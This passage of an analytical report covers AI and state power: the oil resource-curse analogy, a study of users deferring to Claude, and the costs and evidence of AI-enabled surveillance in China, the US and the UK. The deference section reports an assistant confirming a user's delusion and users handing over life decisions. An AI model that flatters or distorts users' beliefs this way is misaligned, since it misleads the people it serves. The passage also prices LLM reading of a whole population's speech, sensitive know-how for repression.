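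Norway is a rich democracy with a great deal of oil. According to Listhaug (2005), in *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway*, it brought the oil wealth under political control through strong government involvement in production and taxes that guaranteed the state a large income. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford, reports that the government could also curb the excesses of its national oil company, Statoil, when it mattered. But Norad's *Will good governance cure the resource curse* notes that Norway already had a functioning democracy and an educated population when it found oil. It quotes a researcher who suggested, jokingly, that other countries could not repeat Norway's success without its people.

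This is fairly encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions when AI arrives. But Norway is only a partial test of the analogy. Oil gave its government another source of money, but the state still needed Norwegians to staff the hospitals, the ministries and the army. AGI could replace both their work and their taxes. AI companies may also be harder to tax than an oil field, which can't move abroad.

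Researchers also dispute the resource curse itself. Frankel argues in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?* (2026) that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway doesn't support the idea that oil and gas necessarily crowd out manufacturing. Drago and Laine's argument, though, is about how governments treat people, not about industry.

The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s and kept much more of the money. If they are right, the effect of AI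 wealth would depend heavily on who collects it. The comparison with oil is a reason to worry about governments' incentives, but it is weak evidence that democracies would fail.

### Deference in conversations with AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of control on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

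They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, they mainly measured the potential for such distortion. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

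| Distortion of | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | 0.01–0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

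These rates are low, but 0.076% of a hundred million daily conversations would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked Claude to script every step of a romance and sent its messages word for word.

The figures are rough. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who later regretted Claude's advice and never mentioned it.

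They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain the increase, but a change in who was leaving ratings might. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. They gave lower ratings than usual when there were signs that Claude had actually distorted their actions, but not when there were signs that it had distorted their view of reality, perhaps because people don't notice that they have come to believe something false.

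The ratings give some support to Christiano's account, because a thumbs-up is easy to measure but doesn't reliably show whether a conversation helped. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a model like those developers use to score responses in training, its scores did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

The link between individual deference to AI and a loss of institutional power is weaker. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of humans and AI assistants will outcompete people working alone before AI replaces people altogether. If the humans defer too much, important work could stop reflecting anyone's values. But their study found the most deference in private life and very little in technical work. Someone who lets Claude write her love letters still has her job and her vote, and a worker can lose her job to a chatbot without ever taking a chatbot's advice.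 Individual deference might make people slower to notice or resist a loss of institutional power, but the study doesn't measure that loss.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist much more than these scenarios suggest. He mainly criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He objects that both treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies, he argues, also have feedback that slows the decline, because people interpret what is happening to them, form coalitions and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He adds that it would be historically unusual for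 a society to slide into catastrophe without serious conflict.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that each system people might use to defend themselves would be under pressure too. For example, voters might want the state to protect jobs while companies used their profits to influence both the state and the voters. They also say people can still intervene, so they don't treat the outcome as inevitable.

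Jedlička is right that a forecast should include opposition. Australians who campaigned against Robodebt, for example, eventually stopped it. But strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve work because others depend on the people taking part, and Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that AI reduces this dependence. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have leverage, but at that stage they are also getting richer and the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička's argument is a reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would win.

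### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so thoroughly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however quickly its abilities improve, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and supervising it. Companies would have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, since customers don't want unpredictable products. Narayanan and Kapoor still worry about inequality and concentrated power, but they think institutions can adapt.

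Slow adoption of AI is a weak objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. Even if human influence declined over 50 years, people could still end up without any. But slow adoption does give people more time to react while they still have some leverage.

The prediction about supervision is a more serious challenge, because people who supervise AI are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to punish firms that insist on strict human oversight. Which side is right probably depends on who pays for the mistakes. If a company's driverless car hits someone, the company pays for it quickly, so it has good reason to keep people watching. But a company may pay nothing when its AI lobbies successfully for a harmful law, so it would gain little by paying someone to prevent this.

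## What AI changes about surveillance

Governments also depend on people to watch their citizens. A secret police force needs informers to report what their neighbours say, clerks to file the reports and officers to read them, and no force has ever had enough people to watch everyone closely. AI weakens this limit, mainly because software can now read a conversation and work out what the speakers mean.

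### How many people the Stasi needed

Close surveillance used to take a lot of labour. According to the Stasi Records Archive, the Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, had just over 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers by 1988. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informers for 1989, in a country of 16 million. That is one employee or informer for every 57 people. At that ratio, China would need about 24.5 million employees and informers.

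Yet the Stasi gathered more information than its analysts could process, as Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, points out. It had plenty of people to collect information but too few to make sense of it. Suppose a man joins a street protest. Surveillance of him takes five steps:

1. Collecting: a camera films the crowd.
2. Identifying: the police match his face to a name.
3. Linking: they connect the name to his address, phone and purchases.
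4. Interpreting: they work out what he believes, whom he trusts and what he is planning.
5. Acting: they question him, stop him from travelling or arrest him.

### Collecting became cheap before AI

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what it cost American federal agents to track one person's movements. Its longest tracking period was 28 days because police had tracked a suspect's car for that long in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2012. An agent cost about $50 an hour, and secretly following a car took five agents in five cars so that one could cover each possible route.

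| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Radio beeper, followed by two agents in a car | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

The savings came mostly from needing fewer people. A beeper still requires two agents to follow its signal all day, but a GPS device requires them only to attach and remove it, which accounts for $200 of the $240.

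These prices are more than a decade old, and they leave out equipment and the cost of reviewing the data. Reviewing one suspect's movements is a small job, but nobody could do it by hand for a whole country. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes this problem at the National Security Agency (NSA), whose mass data collection Edward Snowden revealed. Ball, who reported on the leaks for the Guardian, writes that the agency tried to collect everything but couldn't analyse that much in real time. After spending billions of dollars, the agency could show Congress no better success than a case involving a single $8,500 donation to a Somali terror group.

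AI affects this step mostly by making it worthwhile to keep more data. London has cameras everywhere, as Ball says, but nobody watches most of the footage. Software that can search it gives the cameras' owners a reason to store it.

### Identifying and linking

To identify a stranger in a crowd, the police once needed a witness who knew him or an officer to check his papers. Facial recognition compares his face with a database of photographs instead, and licence-plate readers do much the same for cars. Hangzhou, one of China's most technologically advanced cities, could track cars a decade ago and now tracks pedestrians and cyclists too, according to Weber. (The next section covers how often such systems get it wrong.)

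Anonymous online accounts give less protection than they seem to. Someone who uses an anonymous social media account even once to log in to a delivery service may have linked it to her real name and address. Ball points out that American agencies can legally buy the data that reveals this link.

Linking records about one person was slow when they were on paper. The Stasi Records Archive holds 111 kilometres of the Stasi's documents, including file cards from about 5,700 separate indexes. An officer who wanted everything on one person might have had to search many of them. Ordinary databases solved much of this problem before modern AI, at least where two records shared a phone or identity number. AI helps more when records share no such number, as when one report contains a misspelt name and another contains a description of the same man.

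Linked records can reveal a lot even if nobody knows what people said. *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives the example of two phones that move towards each other, switch off, and switch on again an hour later while moving apart. That pattern suggests a secret meeting. Companies and agencies keep old records, so an investigator can also search those for the pattern, even without having suspected either person at the time.

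### Interpreting without a human reader

Schneier compares two jobs for a private detective. The first is to report where a person went, whom she met and what she bought. The second is to bug her home and report what she said. Computers took over most of the first job long ago, but somebody still had to listen to the recordings. Governments could search for forbidden words, but people easily evaded these searches. A filter for "protest" will miss friends who agree to "go for a walk" on the day of the march.

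A language model can often tell from the rest of a conversation what an ambiguous word such as "walk" means. It can also summarise millions of conversations and sort them by topic. Schneier on Security suggests subtler uses, such as finding a person's confidants by looking at whom they tell secrets to, or uncovering an organisation by finding someone who gives similar instructions to several people, who then pass them on. Schneier concedes that these tools miss important things and get others wrong. People do too, and unlike a good analyst, the software can be copied a million times.

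A rough calculation shows how much human reading this could replace. Suppose an adult speaks 16,000 words a day and a police reader gets through 250 words a minute. In an eight-hour shift, the reader could read a day's speech from seven or eight people. If the Stasi's full-time employees had all done only this, they could have read the daily speech of about 680,000 people, or 4% of East Germany's population. A country with 50 million adults would need nearly 7 million readers to cover them all.

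If a language model did the reading, its developer would charge by the token, which is a word or fragment of a word. English text averages roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so the 800 billion words that the 50 million adults speak each day come to about 1.04 trillion tokens. Prices vary greatly between models and change often, so the table shows what reading those words once would cost at three prices.

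| Price per million tokens | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per adult per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $104,000 | $38 million | $0.76 |
| $1 | $1.04 million | $380 million | $7.59 |
| $10 | $10.4 million | $3.8 billion | $75.92 |

Even at the highest price, reading everything a person said in a year would cost about a quarter as much as following her with five cars for one hour. A government could also have a cheap model read everything and a better one reread whatever looked suspicious. If the better model cost 100 times as much and reread 1% of the text, the total cost would only double.

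This covers only the cost of reading. The government would also have to put a microphone near everyone, transcribe the recordings and store the results. Writing the model's reports and rereading old conversations to make sense of new ones would cost extra. Errors could also be expensive. If the model wrongly flagged one adult in 1,000 each day, the police would have 50,000 false leads to check daily. Written messages would be much cheaper to process than speech because they are already text, but the government would still have to obtain them.

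A government can also know what people say without knowing what they will do. In 2024 tens of thousands of Chinese students began cycling 65 kilometres overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. Weber writes that the authorities watched the students for weeks with cameras and drones but were still surprised by the rides' popularity, and abruptly banned the rides when bicycles blocked the highway.

### Acting still takes people

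The Stasi needed officers to secretly break into flats, intimidate dissidents and disrupt opposition groups. Software can now impose some penalties without them. If people need an app to pay or travel, whoever controls the app can cancel a dissident's train ticket and still let her buy food.

Weber describes a hypothetical case in which a police officer, after a protest, tells an AI system to make sure it doesn't happen again. The system identifies everyone who took part, bars them from public transport for two days and warns their friends to avoid them. It then makes each of them spend an hour a day with a chatbot that mixes interrogation with indoctrination, and keeps the penalties in place for anyone who refuses. The nearest real system he describes is one that Lenovo introduced in March 2025, with the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang as its first users. It can carry out decisions as well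 as suggest them, but for now people set its goals and approve crucial decisions.

Physical force has changed less. Police in Hangzhou have a humanoid robot, but Chinese robots may only identify suspicious behaviour and guide people, not arrest them. Weber quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei, who argues that China's millions of informers have done more than cameras or AI to suppress dissent. Weber agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, but he expects robots to take over some of that work.

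A government that relies on people to act also has to keep them willing. The Stasi's files didn't stop citizens from occupying its offices from December 1989 and storming its Berlin headquarters the following January. (Whether machines could replace reluctant officers is a question for a later section.)

### What China does now

China has gone furthest in combining the steps. Weber counts 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people, and more mobile phones than citizens. For the past 15 years the authorities have concentrated on merging data, because cities bought systems from different firms and the police often couldn't connect theirs to other city services. They have started sharing data across provincial borders in two regions that hold about a fifth of the population, one around Beijing with 109 million people and one around Shanghai with 174 million.

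China's leaders can also use merged data to check on their own officials. A local official can't easily play down a riot in his report if Beijing has the camera footage. This weakens one of Hayek's reasons for expecting central authorities to act on poor information, though footage doesn't record why people act as they do. The system is unfinished. Reports from Tibet still pass through layers of bureaucrats, and the national command centre Weber describes is only planned.

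He says the latest language models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras at once for, say, a person in a green hoodie, but he doesn't say how often police do this or how well it works. The cameras and the regional data sharing are better evidence of what the state does routinely.

### What the United States does now

The clearest American example is immigration enforcement. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built an app called ELITE for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It combines data from government agencies and other sources, puts possible targets on a map, and gives officers a dossier on each with a score for how reliable the information is. For *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, Loftus (2026) spoke to five ICE officials from different regions, who said the app is standard on every deportation officer's phone. They also said officers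 without completed background checks were still at work, and one officer told him that new recruits could use the app before passing their checks.

ELITE handles the steps from collecting data to interpreting it, but ICE still needs officers to make arrests. ICE hired more than 12,000 people in a surge that coincided with the app's arrival. In July 2026 it arrested over 51,000 people, according to *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). Neither article shows how many of those arrests depended on the app.

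Police also use cameras that read the licence plate of every passing car. Epstein (2026) writes in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that when local forces in Massachusetts install such systems, including those made by Flock, federal agencies often benefit too. Cameras that a town buys to find stolen cars may therefore help a federal agency locate immigrants.

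Epstein works for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, which campaigns against these systems. He says that software from Palantir and another company, Babel Street, flags criticism of the Trump administration as suspicious, but he doesn't show how the software does it. A narrower claim has somewhat more support. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) cites press reports that the government used AI in 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts under a programme known as "Catch and Revoke".

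Ball describes a much worse scenario, in which the FBI runs hundreds of fake AI personas that join activists' private chat groups and learn where they plan to meet. He presents it as a near-future hypothetical but argues that existing models could do this and that only policy and budgets prevent it. Lazar told him that people keep their liberal rights for now only through "the good fortune of incompetence". Ball is probably right that AI could do the reading and run the fake personas, but the mass arrests in his scenario would still require many officers and courts willing to cooperate.

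### What the United Kingdom does now

Much less is public about British intelligence agencies. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, said their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information in a "sea of data". The British government has promised £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology with national security uses, which may include AI.

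Privacy International, a campaigning charity, infers from such clues that the agencies probably use AI to analyse people's feelings, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick intelligence targets. It acknowledges in a companion report that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. These uses are plausible, but nobody outside the agencies can confirm them.

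The Intercept (2016) reported on documents about UK intelligence agencies' "bulk personal datasets", large collections of information about whole groups of people. According to a Privacy International lawyer it quoted, these can include medical records, financial data and the petitions people have signed, and the agencies themselves admit that most of the people in them aren't suspected of anything. Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws* reports that in 2023 the agencies asked the government to loosen the rules on these datasets so that they could train AI on them. The request doesn't show whether they have since done so.

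### How companies' data reaches governments

A record of someone's movements is much more dangerous when a government has it than when a company does, because a government can arrest or deport people, while a company usually watches them to sell them things. Governments can buy data instead of collecting it themselves. According to procurement records that Cox describes, ICE plans to pay LexisNexis, a data company, millions of dollars for continued access to data that ICE can feed into a Palantir system.

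Data can pass through contractors as well. In 2021 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would host data for British intelligence agencies. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* (2026) warns that AI companies with consumer products increasingly take military and government contracts. Such a contract gives a company a reason to keep the government happy, though it doesn't prove that the company hands over its customers' conversations.

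AI may also increase the supply of commercial data. Google once planned to choose advertisements based on the contents of people's emails, but later stopped. Schneier on Security attributes this to the poor quality of keyword data, and predicts that companies will start using people's conversations again once AI can understand them. If so, advertisers would pay for the analysis, and a government could buy the results.

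In March 2026 a senator asked FBI director Kash Patel whether the bureau was buying Americans' location data. Patel answered that it buys commercially available information and had gained valuable intelligence from it. Uren (2026), in *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, took this as confirmation. But the FBI later said that Patel's answer did not refer to location data, according to FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance*. The bureau buys data about people but hasn't confirmed that this includes location data.

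Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases, arguing that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use it to catch child molesters and cartel leaders. Uren replies that the FBI, unlike other buyers, has coercive powers over Americans. It would need a warrant to get similar data from a phone company. He accepts that the bureau may be using the data reasonably, but Patel didn't explain how it uses the data or protects people's rights, so Congress has no way to tell. For Pettit, this lack of oversight would be a loss of freedom even if the FBI never misused the data.

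## What studies show about surveillance and political control

For Pettit, unchecked surveillance reduces freedom even if it changes nobody's behaviour. Researchers have also tried to measure whether it does change behaviour, mostly in China, where police in different places acquired surveillance technology at different times.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether Chinese cities have less unrest after their police buy facial recognition. They took 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database that software compiles from news reports. They also identified 28,023 contracts between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies, out of nearly three million government contracts.

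A simple comparison of cities that bought a lot of facial recognition with cities that bought little wouldn't show whether the technology reduces protests, because unrest leads police to buy more. When unrest in a city rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely figures vary), security agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A city could therefore have a lot of facial recognition and many protests even if the technology worked.

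Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Rain, thunder and visibility affect whether people protest, mainly on days when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers estimated how much unrest each city's weather would normally bring, then checked whether the same weather brought less where police had already bought more facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition and cameras combined cut it by about half. If the weather would normally bring eight extra incidents, a city would have six with more facial recognition and four with more of both. Cameras alone had no detectable effect.

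The weather's effect did not shrink noticeably when hospitals, schools and other public bodies bought AI, so the result doesn't just reflect local governments that like new technology. But the police systems weren't assigned at random, and forces that bought many of them may also have been recruiting more informers. The contracts also don't show how police used what they bought. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter was only just distinguishable from zero. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

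A 2026 conference paper, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reached a similar result with different data. Its researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. Cameras alone didn't reduce the total number of protests in a city. In the most heavily filmed places, they reduced protests within 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved a few hundred metres away. Moving a short distance can take a crowd out of a camera's view, but organisers can't easily avoid police who know their names. The citywide finding is a correlation, so other differences between the cities could explain part of it.

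Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded more and more incidents of dissent as digital control has deepened. This doesn't contradict the other studies. For example, if grievances over unpaid wages and seized land would have raised the number of protests by half, but surveillance prevented a quarter of all protests, there would still be about 12% more than before.

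### More arrests and less welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance makes it cheaper to prevent protests by arresting people beforehand than by keeping them content. A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints has to spend money on welfare and public services, so that the milder critics stay at home and the committed ones have too few people to march with. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

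Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a police system that China built in phases. The first phase linked population records to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted her local police, who sent officers to stop her. The second phase added street cameras. Some areas completed each phase before others, so Xu could compare how repression changed in counties with and without a finished system.

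After the first phase, counties with the system spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical model. Their welfare spending still grew, but by less than elsewhere. The shortfall was about 31 million yuan per county per year, slightly more than the 29 million yuan of extra security spending.

For the second phase, Xu used 4,531 detentions from a US government commission's database of political prisoners. Counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, while the average for all counties was 0.13. That is a large proportional increase, but across the roughly 660 pilot counties it comes to only about 65 more recorded prisoners a year. A few arrests could still prevent many protests if police detained the people who organise others.

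Both measures have flaws. Security budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime, and the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. The prisoner database misses people whose detention never became known abroad. By 2017 the difference in arrests between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Police may already have arrested most active dissidents, or dissidents may have learned to hide, and Xu couldn't tell which. Much of the system also predates modern AI, so the study is evidence about digital surveillance in general.

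Kulveit and colleagues feared that governments would neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed. Xu's welfare result suggests that a government may also give people less, including those who never protest, once it no longer needs to keep them content.

In an interview with Cheung (2024), Minxin Pei also describes China's approach as preventive, though, as Weber noted, he credits informers more than technology. Beraja and colleagues found that police who bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that software replaces some patrols, but it doesn't show that software replaces informers, who don't appear in police recruitment figures.

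### What surveillance does to the people watched

Informers can do damage long after they stop reporting. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared places in East Germany on either side of administrative borders, where the density of Stasi spies changed but other conditions should have been similar. After reunification, people in places where the density had been higher trusted one another and public institutions less. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The 2016 version of the paper also reported less social activity in these places, and more people moving away throughout the 1990s and 2000s.

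The border comparison is convincing only if nothing else that affects trust or income changed at the same borders. The results also may not apply to cameras, which give people no reason to suspect their friends. In an experiment with students in two regions of China, Xu (2023) found that digital surveillance was less likely than in-person spying to undermine trust between people or the regime's legitimacy, though both deterred political participation. A national survey and people's behaviour after a large explosion in Tianjin in 2015 were consistent with these findings. If the findings are right, digital surveillance could give a government much of the Stasi's control with less social damage, and therefore less resistance.

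People in democracies also avoid lawful behaviour because it might look suspicious, which researchers call a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study tracked views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell abruptly after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, and the longer-term trend also worsened. However, view counts can't show why any particular reader stayed away, and interest in a subject can fall for other reasons.

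To test whether the possibility of surveillance makes people censor themselves, Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, less than two years after the government had violently put down mass protests. A randomly chosen group read a reminder that the government might be able to see what they did online. They answered sensitive questions 3.3 percentage points less often than people who got no reminder. The drop was 6.1 points among people who regularly used foreign media and 0.9 points among the rest. Assuring another group that encryption protected their answers made no detectable difference.

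These effects are fairly small, but everyone in the survey already lived under surveillance, so Karpa measured only the effect of one more reminder of it. The effect of the surveillance itself could be much larger. Declining to answer a survey question is also a much smaller decision than staying away from a protest.

In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that monitoring makes Chinese citizens comply more in everyday matters, partly because they watch one another, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and reconsider the risk. Their *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (2025) reports two survey experiments with over 2,000 people, in which reactions to learning the state's aims depended on how intrusive the measure was.

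### How repression spoils a ruler's information

The people who became most cautious in Kazakhstan probably knew the most about politics, and a worried ruler would want to know what they think. The dictator's information problem is that frightened people hide their complaints, so a ruler can't easily find out how unpopular he is. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, says this is why authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. If a government misjudges the public mood, a small protest can unexpectedly grow into a revolution, as in East Germany.

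Harari expected AI to turn central control of information into an advantage for dictatorships. The political scientist Eddie Yang found a reason to doubt this, which he called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma." AI learns from what people write, so the more a government represses them, the less they reveal and the less its censorship software can learn. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduced the abstract in which Yang described the dilemma.

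According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He examined how well AI could learn to censor from such data. Its accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased, and it fell most during crises, when people write things they would normally keep to themselves. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, which China doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly. Neither Yang's abstract nor Farrell's account gives the size of the loss in accuracy, so it could be minor or serious.

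Yang's later *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) argues that better algorithms and more computing power don't solve the problem either. Law's *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) describes foreign data as only a partial remedy, because people abroad discuss different topics, in different words, than people in China would if they could. But many language models now learn from text written all over the world, so a censor who adapts one automatically gets some of the benefit of foreign data. Yang also studied public posts, and a government that reads private messages will see franker ones, at least until people become as careful there.

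A reader of Farrell's article raised the more basic objection that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, relying on local officials and informants, and may not need better data now. Yang's result also has little bearing on facial recognition, because a person who hides her opinions is no harder to recognise by her face.

### The calibration dilemma

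A government that uses software to look for unknown opponents by scoring everyone must decide how high a score counts as suspicious. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A lower threshold catches more opponents who would otherwise organise unnoticed, but it also catches more innocent people, who may become angry.

False alarms can far outnumber correct identifications because opponents are rare. If 10,000 people in a population of 50 million are organisers, software that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 9,900 organisers and about 500,000 other people.

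- Organisers flagged: 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900
- Other people flagged: 49,990,000 × 0.01 = 499,900
- Organisers as a share of everyone flagged: 9,900 / 509,800 = 1.9%

The table adds two stricter thresholds. All the rates are invented. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that companies selling such software may overstate its reliability.

| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Other people flagged | Share of flagged people who are organisers |
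|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9,900 | 100 | 499,900 | 1.9% |
| Medium (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,990 | 13.8% |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,999 | 50% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian think the dilemma will persist however good AI becomes, because opponents will stay rare, people will keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials will keep adjusting figures to please their superiors. They accept that AI works much better when police already have a suspect and only need to confirm who he is. Police often use facial recognition this way, so the dilemma doesn't contradict the evidence that facial recognition reduces protest.

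### Whether false alarms restrain a ruler

The 510,000 flags would restrain a ruler only if checking them took a lot of labor or ignoring the errors harmed the ruler. Checking them may take little labor. If an officer needs an hour for each person and works 2,000 hours a year, about 255 officers could check the whole list in a year. The Stasi had far more full-time employees for a much smaller population. The work would grow if the software kept flagging new people, but even 510,000 new names every week would take only about 13,300 officers.

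A second automatic check could also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave 9,801 organisers and 4,999 other people on the list, so about two thirds would be organisers. But the mistakes might not be independent. A choir leader whose messages make her look like an organiser to one program will probably look like one to any other that reads the same messages. If the second check also flagged half of the people wrongly listed by the first, organisers would still make up less than 4% of the list.

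Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that rare targets produce many false alarms at a given error rate, but their claim that "no amount of processing power" can change this arithmetic is too strong, because the error rate can change. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce only 500 false alarms, and 95% of its flags would be correct. It is much less certain that any software could achieve this with people who are trying to hide.

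A ruler might also not care about the errors. In the example, an organiser has a 99% chance of being on the list and anyone else has a 1% chance, so staying out of politics is still by far the safer choice, even though 98% of the people on the list are innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false alarms teach people that obedience doesn't guarantee safety, which should weaken the incentive to obey. But the incentive would disappear only if the software flagged people who stay out of politics nearly as often as organisers.

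Some rulers may even want a general fear of being watched. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is looking. They think the bluff fails once people see the system make mistakes. But a mistake can also frighten people by showing that anyone might be next. Research on censorship gives another reason for caution about this claim. According to PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff*, Zirui Yang argues that when Chinese censors also remove trivial material, people come to see censorship as normal and object to it less.

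Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example of errors backfiring is China's pandemic health codes. An app rated people green, yellow or red, and a red code could confine them to their homes, sometimes by mistake and with no workable way to appeal. Anger at the restrictions contributed to protests in several cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the rules that December, though the economy was also suffering. The codes were supposed to measure the risk of infection, not disloyalty, so the episode is better evidence that people resist severe restrictions on daily life than that they resist software for finding dissidents.

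In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. Officials had chosen whom to stop and labelled them falsely on purpose, not because of a software error.

Errors protect freedom when someone has to do substantial work before a flag can hurt anyone. If police must show a judge separate evidence for each arrest, a list that is 98% wrong is nearly useless to them. Errors also protect organisers the software misses, who can keep working. But when a penalty is automatic, takes little effort to impose and cannot be appealed, errors only spread the harm to more people. A government that bars all 510,000 flagged people from trains for a week stops nearly every organiser from travelling, along with half a million others. Robodebt's errors likewise harmed people for years without stopping the scheme.

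### From fewer protests to lasting rule

There is fairly good evidence that digital surveillance deters some protest in China. Researchers have found the effect by comparing cities' responses to the weather, by mapping cameras and by running experiments with students, and these methods don't all have the same flaws. The deterrence seems to come mainly from identifying people, since cameras alone do little. Surveillance doesn't deter all protest, and nobody has shown that the effect lasts for decades.

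These studies can't show whether surveillance keeps a government in power permanently. Xu and Beraja and colleagues compare places within China, all of which the Communist Party governed throughout. Their methods can show that one city had fewer protests than another, but not whether the party would have fallen without the technology. A government can also survive many small protests and then fall to one large one, or to a split among its own leaders.

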